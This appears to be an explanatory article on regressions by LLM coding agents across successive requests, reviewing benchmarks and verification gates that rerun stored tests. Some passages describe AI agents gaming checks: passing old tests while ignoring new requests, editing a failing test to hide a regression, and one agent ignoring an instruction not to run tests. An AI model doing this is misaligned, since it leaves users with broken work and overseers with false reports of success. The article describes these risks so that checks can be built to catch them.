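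After every turn, the researchers ran the benchmark's original tests. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, and depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks ended with a lower pass rate than after the first turn. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and it lost 14.3 of those 17.8 points in the two turns about invalid inputs and text.

Ma and colleagues also labelled 384 failures by cause. In 28.6% of them, new validation code rejected inputs that the specification allows, and in 26.6%, new logic contradicted existing logic. The model had forgotten or overwritten an earlier constraint in only 16.4%. Most failures therefore came from fitting new code to old code, and reminding the model of earlier requests won't fix that.

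### A gate with one retry

The gate in this study, which the researchers call a Verification Gate, works as follows:

1. After each turn from the second onwards, run the tests and compare the pass rate with the previous turn's.
2. If the rate has fallen, give the model the number of failed tests, the full code of the last passing version and the current request, and ask it to try again from that version.
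3. Keep the retry if it passes at least as many tests as the version it replaces. Otherwise, keep the version that triggered the retry.

The researchers compared the gate with a recap, which restates the earlier requests before each new one. The table shows average pass rates and the share of tasks that ended with a lower pass rate than they started with.

| Model and strategy | First turn | Last turn | Tasks with regressions |
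|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, neither | 87.6% | 75.8% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, recap | 91.2% | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, gate | 91.1% | 87.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, both | 90.5% | 87.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neither | 76.1% | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recap | 76.1% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gate | 76.1% | 47.3% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 76.1% | 42.3% | 59.4% |

These effects are much larger than the three points that backtracking added to UTDebug, but the experiment favours the gate in several ways. One is that the DeepSeek runs started from different scores. Neither strategy does anything before the second turn, yet the run without them scored 87.6% on the first turn and the other three scored 90.5% to 91.2%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the model's online service. Relative to its first-turn score, DeepSeek lost 11.8 points with neither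 strategy, 11.1 with the recap and 3.2 with the gate. Measured this way, the gate's advantage falls from 12.1 points to 8.6, and the recap's is only 0.7. The Llama runs all started at 76.1%, so that comparison doesn't have this problem.

The gate also used the scoring tests, so its gain is partly a gain in the proxy pass rate. It gave the model more attempts too, an average of 1.08 extra per task for DeepSeek and 2.29 for Llama. A fairer control would have allowed the same number of retries without using the tests.

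This gate is weaker than it could be because it compares each version only with the previous one. If the retry does no better, the loop accepts the regression, which makes some sense because the user still wants the new feature. But the next comparison then starts from the lower pass rate. Suppose a program drops from 100% to 80% in the third turn and the retry fails. If it scores 80% again in the fourth turn, the gate detects no regression, and the loop never again prompts the model to restore the lost behaviour. Comparing each version with the best one so far would at least continue to show the loss.

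### Requests that nobody scored

The original tests cover only the request in the first turn. The researchers ran them unchanged through the fifth turn. From the sixth, they rewrote the calls to work with a class but kept the same expected outputs. No test checked whether the function rejected invalid inputs, cached anything or logged its calls.

A model could therefore have returned its first program unchanged until the sixth turn, wrapped it in a class on that turn, and repeated that class to the end. It would have finished with no regressions despite ignoring six of the seven follow-up requests. The retry may even encourage this, because the prompt contains all the old code and the easiest way to pass the old tests is to change very little of it.

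There is no sign that the models did this on purpose. Without the gate, DeepSeek's programs grew from 15 lines to 163 on average, but the published results don't include program lengths for the gated runs, or any other measure of whether the retries carried out the new requests. The study shows that a gate can preserve the behaviour its tests cover, but not how much new work a user would give up in exchange.

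### Long maintenance without a gate

Real projects have larger test suites and longer histories. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from 68 Python projects, and each task covers an average of 233 days of development. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another edits the code to meet them. The cycle repeats up to 20 times.

Most of the 20 models in the study got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a passing test. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, managed more than half. The measure is strict, since a single broken test in any round counts against the whole task. An agent that used all 20 rounds and had a 7% chance of breaking a test in each would get through the task without breaking any only 23% of the time.

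The prompts also forbid both agents to run any tests. An outside system runs them after the edit, and the edit stays regardless of the result. SWE-CI therefore measures how often agents break code when they can't test their edits first. Its results are a good reason to want a gate, but they don't show how well one works.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten recent models on 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, with the code left by the previous request. It can write and run its own tests. Hidden tests for all the requests so far then check the result, but the agent never learns the outcome, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass.

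| Model | All hidden tests pass at the end | Every request right at once, nothing ever broken | A passing test broke along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The figures are shares of chains, averaged over eight attempts. They fall so low because each request adds a small risk of failure. If *h* is the chance that a request causes a failure when no earlier request has, the share of chains with no failure after 20 requests is (1 − *h*)^20. This share is 54% when *h* is 3% and 29% when *h* is 6%, close to the range in the middle column.

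Regressions made up 37% to 55% of these first failures, depending on the model. A language model assigned the causes, and in an earlier round of labelling, two language-model judges chose the same label only 55% of the time. However, the hidden tests gave similar results. In 31% to 45% of chains with a failure, the first failed change broke a passing test, and in another 4% to 8%, it did so while also failing the new request.

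In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where an edit broke a passing test, the test was for an earlier request that the agent had already handled in the same chain. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change how some decorators (wrappers that modify a function) worked, having written them for an earlier request. It searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve, found that the decorators had been added only in the latest commit, and concluded that there was nothing to protect. Two of the earlier request's tests then failed.

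Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. The mistakes also affected later work. Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the request that followed an undetected mistake, starting once from the agent's own code and once from the developers' code at the same point. The models failed 22% to 29% of attempts when they started from the agent's code, compared with 6% to 14% when they started from the developers' code. For one of the three models, Claude Fable 5, the difference could be due to chance.

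### A single message after each failure

The researchers then added an outside check. After each failed request, the agent received one message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with individual models gaining 1 to 22 percentage points. In related runs, successfully repaired code was as safe to build on as code that had been right from the start.

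But the repair round also increased the share of chains in which a passing test broke, by 3 to 9 points. The agent had evidence that something was wrong but no information about what it was, and nothing compared its repair with the previous version. A gate could have rejected the repairs that broke more than they fixed.

Giving an agent more information helped more than giving it more attempts. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as sending the bare message three times. The tests came from the projects' developers, so following them usually brought the code closer to correct. The earlier finding that details of failed tests led models to damage correct code involved model-written tests, many of which were wrong.

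A second model reran the suspicious cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it.

### Keeping the tests from every request

A project should therefore store the tests for each request with the code and rerun them on every later edit, so that the model doesn't have to remember what was promised in an earlier conversation. With these tests, GPT-5.6 would have found two failures instead of only a recent commit.

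The old tests alone can miss a regression, as the palindrome function shows. Suppose the first request is for the function itself, the second for an error whenever the input isn't a whole number, and the third for support for numbers written as text. To meet the third request, the model first converts every input to a whole number. This turns 12.5 into 12, so the function returns 22 instead of reporting an error.

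| Test | Request it came from | Result after the third edit |
|---|---|---|
| 123 → 131 | first | pass |
| 12.5 → error | second | returns 22, fail |
| the text "123" → error | second | returns 131, fail |
| the text "123" → 131 | third | pass |

This edit would pass a test suite generated from the first request alone. The tests from the second request catch the mistake with 12.5, but they also wrongly fail the edit for its handling of text, which the third request deliberately changes.

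Counting passed tests is a poor rule for such a sequence. Each request brings new tests that the old code fails, so almost any working feature raises the total, even if it breaks several old tests. A better rule keeps the two jobs apart:

keep the edit if it passes the new request's tests and breaks no stored test, apart from those the request overrules

The rule against breaking passing tests, from the earlier comparison, applies here with an exception for intended changes. One wrong test can block good edits, so only trusted tests, including those that came with the project, should be able to reject an edit without review. If a generated test fails, the loop can show the old and new outputs to a person, who can often tell quickly which is right.

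If no edit passes within the allowed attempts, the loop should keep the old version and report the request as unfinished, so that the next request doesn't build on a regression.

No published experiment appears to have tested this arrangement. The agents in BOBA could leave tests behind, but later edits did not have to pass them.

### Refactoring

Refactoring changes how code is organised without changing what it does. It suits a gate unusually well, because the tests can use the old program's outputs as the correct answers, and the old program can be kept if the edit fails. Since the old code already passes its tests, the gate should accept an edit that breaks no tests instead of requiring a higher pass rate.

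*RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) tested such a loop on ten Java projects, using 10,000 pairs of a method and a test that passed on the original code. StarCoder2, an open model from 2024, rewrote the code, and 68.4% of its versions compiled and passed. Simple automatic fixes, such as restoring deleted imports and closing brackets, raised this to 80.3%. For the rest, another model explained each failure and StarCoder2 tried again, up to ten times, which raised the total to 93.4%.

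Nearly half of the improvement thus came from fixes that needed no language model. These fixes are the least likely to overfit, because adding a missing import has little to do with the expected output of a particular test. The later gains are less certain, because the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to score them. The loop ran only the tests associated with the edited code, so it could have missed damage elsewhere in the project.

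An unchanged program would also pass these tests. When comparing models' first attempts, Cordeiro and colleagues used a separate tool to exclude outputs that contained no refactoring. A loop needs the same check after each repair, because a model can fix a failing refactoring by restoring the original code.

The study relied on existing tests, but a refactoring loop can also run the old and new versions on thousands of generated inputs and reject the edit if any output differs. This works best for code that only turns inputs into outputs, and takes more setup for code that writes files or depends on the time of day. It also keeps any bugs in the old program, which should be fixed in a separate request.

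### Whether agents' own tests help them

If agents tested their own work well enough, there would be less need for a gate. Chen, Peng and colleagues first let agents decide whether to write tests on SWE-bench problems, then changed the instructions to encourage or discourage new test files. For each of four models, the number of problems solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant, but the new instructions substantially changed how much computing three of the models used.

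Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, told agents not to run tests at all. They gave 200 SWE-bench problems to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, to Codex with GPT-5.2, and to a weaker open-source agent. The two commercial agents' solve rates fell by an average of 1.25 percentage points when told not to run tests. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long, while Codex used at most 14% fewer tokens.

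The ban on running tests was only an instruction, and Claude Code sometimes ignored it. When the researchers blocked the commands on 100 of the problems, it solved 63%, compared with 67% when it could run tests. Together, the two commercial agents solved 21 problems only with testing and 16 only without it. These counts are too small to rule out a real benefit from testing of up to about four percentage points.

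Self-testing may do so little because agents' tests tend to agree with their code. Lin and colleagues looked at problems that an agent failed both with and without testing. Where the agent had tested its edit, at least one test run had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex. These figures somewhat overstate how convincing the false reassurance was, because one passing run doesn't mean that everything passed.

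BOBA's results with newer models support the same conclusion. The hidden tests rejected 8.3% of the submissions that followed a passing test run, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The published shares imply a rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run. But agents also fix mistakes they find while testing, and comparing finished submissions can't show how many.

These tests can still be useful to a gate. The experiments all measure whether a test helps an agent with its current request. A test that doesn't help with that can still catch a regression ten requests later, because it records something that used to work. But the results do suggest that passing the agent's own tests isn't enough reason to accept an edit.

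### Slow suites

Rerunning stored tests is often cheap compared with writing the code. Cuadron and Gupta estimate the computing cost of one hidden check, which typically takes 16 to 17 seconds to run, at about a tenth of a cent. Using the agents cost roughly 45 cents to $1.10 per request. These figures exclude the cost of writing and maintaining tests, and many of the projects were small, whereas large projects can have test suites that run for hours.

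A loop can run only the tests that an edit is likely to affect. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) maps each source file to related tests, using names, imports and function calls. The agent looks up the files it has changed, runs the listed tests and fixes what it broke. On 100 SWE-bench problems with a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, the share of previously passing tests that the agent's edits broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%.

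This result is much weaker than it looks. The number of broken tests fell from 562 to 155, but two problems account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests. In one, the agent broke 322 tests without the map and 12 with it. In the other, it broke 80 without the map and none with it, because it produced no edit. The share of edits that broke at least one test didn't fall. It was 30.2% without the map and 33.3% with it.

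Alonso and colleagues also report that telling the agent to write tests first, without giving it the map, raised the share of broken tests to 9.94% (799 failures). Three Django problems accounted for 603 of these failures, and on two of those problems the agent with ordinary instructions produced no edit to compare. Neither result is a firm basis for choosing how to prompt an agent.

The map is still a sensible way to save time. The gate can run the mapped tests after each attempt to give the model quick feedback, then run the full suite once before accepting the edit. If that takes too long, the full suite can run overnight, but the loop should then keep the last version that passed it so that it can revert if needed.

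### Unreliable tests

Flaky tests can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, because they depend on timing, a network or the order in which they run. If 20 tests each fail at random 5% of the time, a rule that rejects an edit when any test fails will reject a good edit 64% of the time.

The usual remedy is to rerun a failing test and count the failure only if it repeats. If the gate requires three failures in a row, the same 20 tests would block a good edit about one time in 400. But rerunning also hides real bugs that appear only sometimes. If an edit makes a reliable test fail half the time, the gate will catch it only one time in eight.

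It is therefore better to run the test equally often on the old and new versions. A test that fails on both is unreliable and shouldn't be used to accept or reject edits until somebody fixes it. A test that passed ten times out of ten on the old version and six out of ten on the new one has probably found a regression.

False alarms do less harm than they once did, at least if they contain no misleading details. Cuadron and Gupta randomly told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed, then gave them a round to repair it. The code still passed afterwards about 98% of the time. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of the outside check.

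An agent that receives such a message can investigate and decide that nothing is wrong. A flaky test's name and error message could lead an agent to "fix" working code, so flaky tests may do more damage in practice than in this experiment.

### Tests that a new request makes obsolete

A stored test can fail because the user has changed the requirement, as with the text input to the palindrome function. A gate can't distinguish this from a regression using the test result alone. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* gives an example from Apache Druid, a database, in which one commit changed 18 methods and a test stopped passing. The test called two of those methods directly, but the failure came from a helper class that had begun to store the original event instead of a copy. The developers updated the test.

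Models can make such updates, and in the paper's 500 Java cases they did best when given the failure message, the code changes and the related unchanged code together. Supplying this context to the Codex agent raised its success rate on difficult cases by two thirds.

But the task of updating tests assumes that the new code is right. An updated test has to pass on the new version and keep its original purpose, and only the first is easy to check. If a loop lets the model update any failing test, the model can easily hide any regression by changing the test that caught it.

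The loop should therefore identify obsolete tests before the edit. It can show a model the new request and the stored tests, but no new code, and ask which tests the request contradicts. The model has to quote the words of the request that overrule each test. A person approves the list, and the gate then treats every other test failure as a regression. For the palindrome function, the list would contain the test that expects an error for the text "123", but not the one for 12.5.

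Some edits change how a function is called but not what it should return. For example, when a function moves into a class, tests that use the old call stop working, even though their expected outputs are still correct. Ma and colleagues dealt with this by having a program rewrite only the calls. A gate can allow such test changes without review, as long as it checks that the inputs and expected outputs are unchanged.

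If an unlisted test fails and the model argues that it is obsolete, the loop should stop and ask a person.
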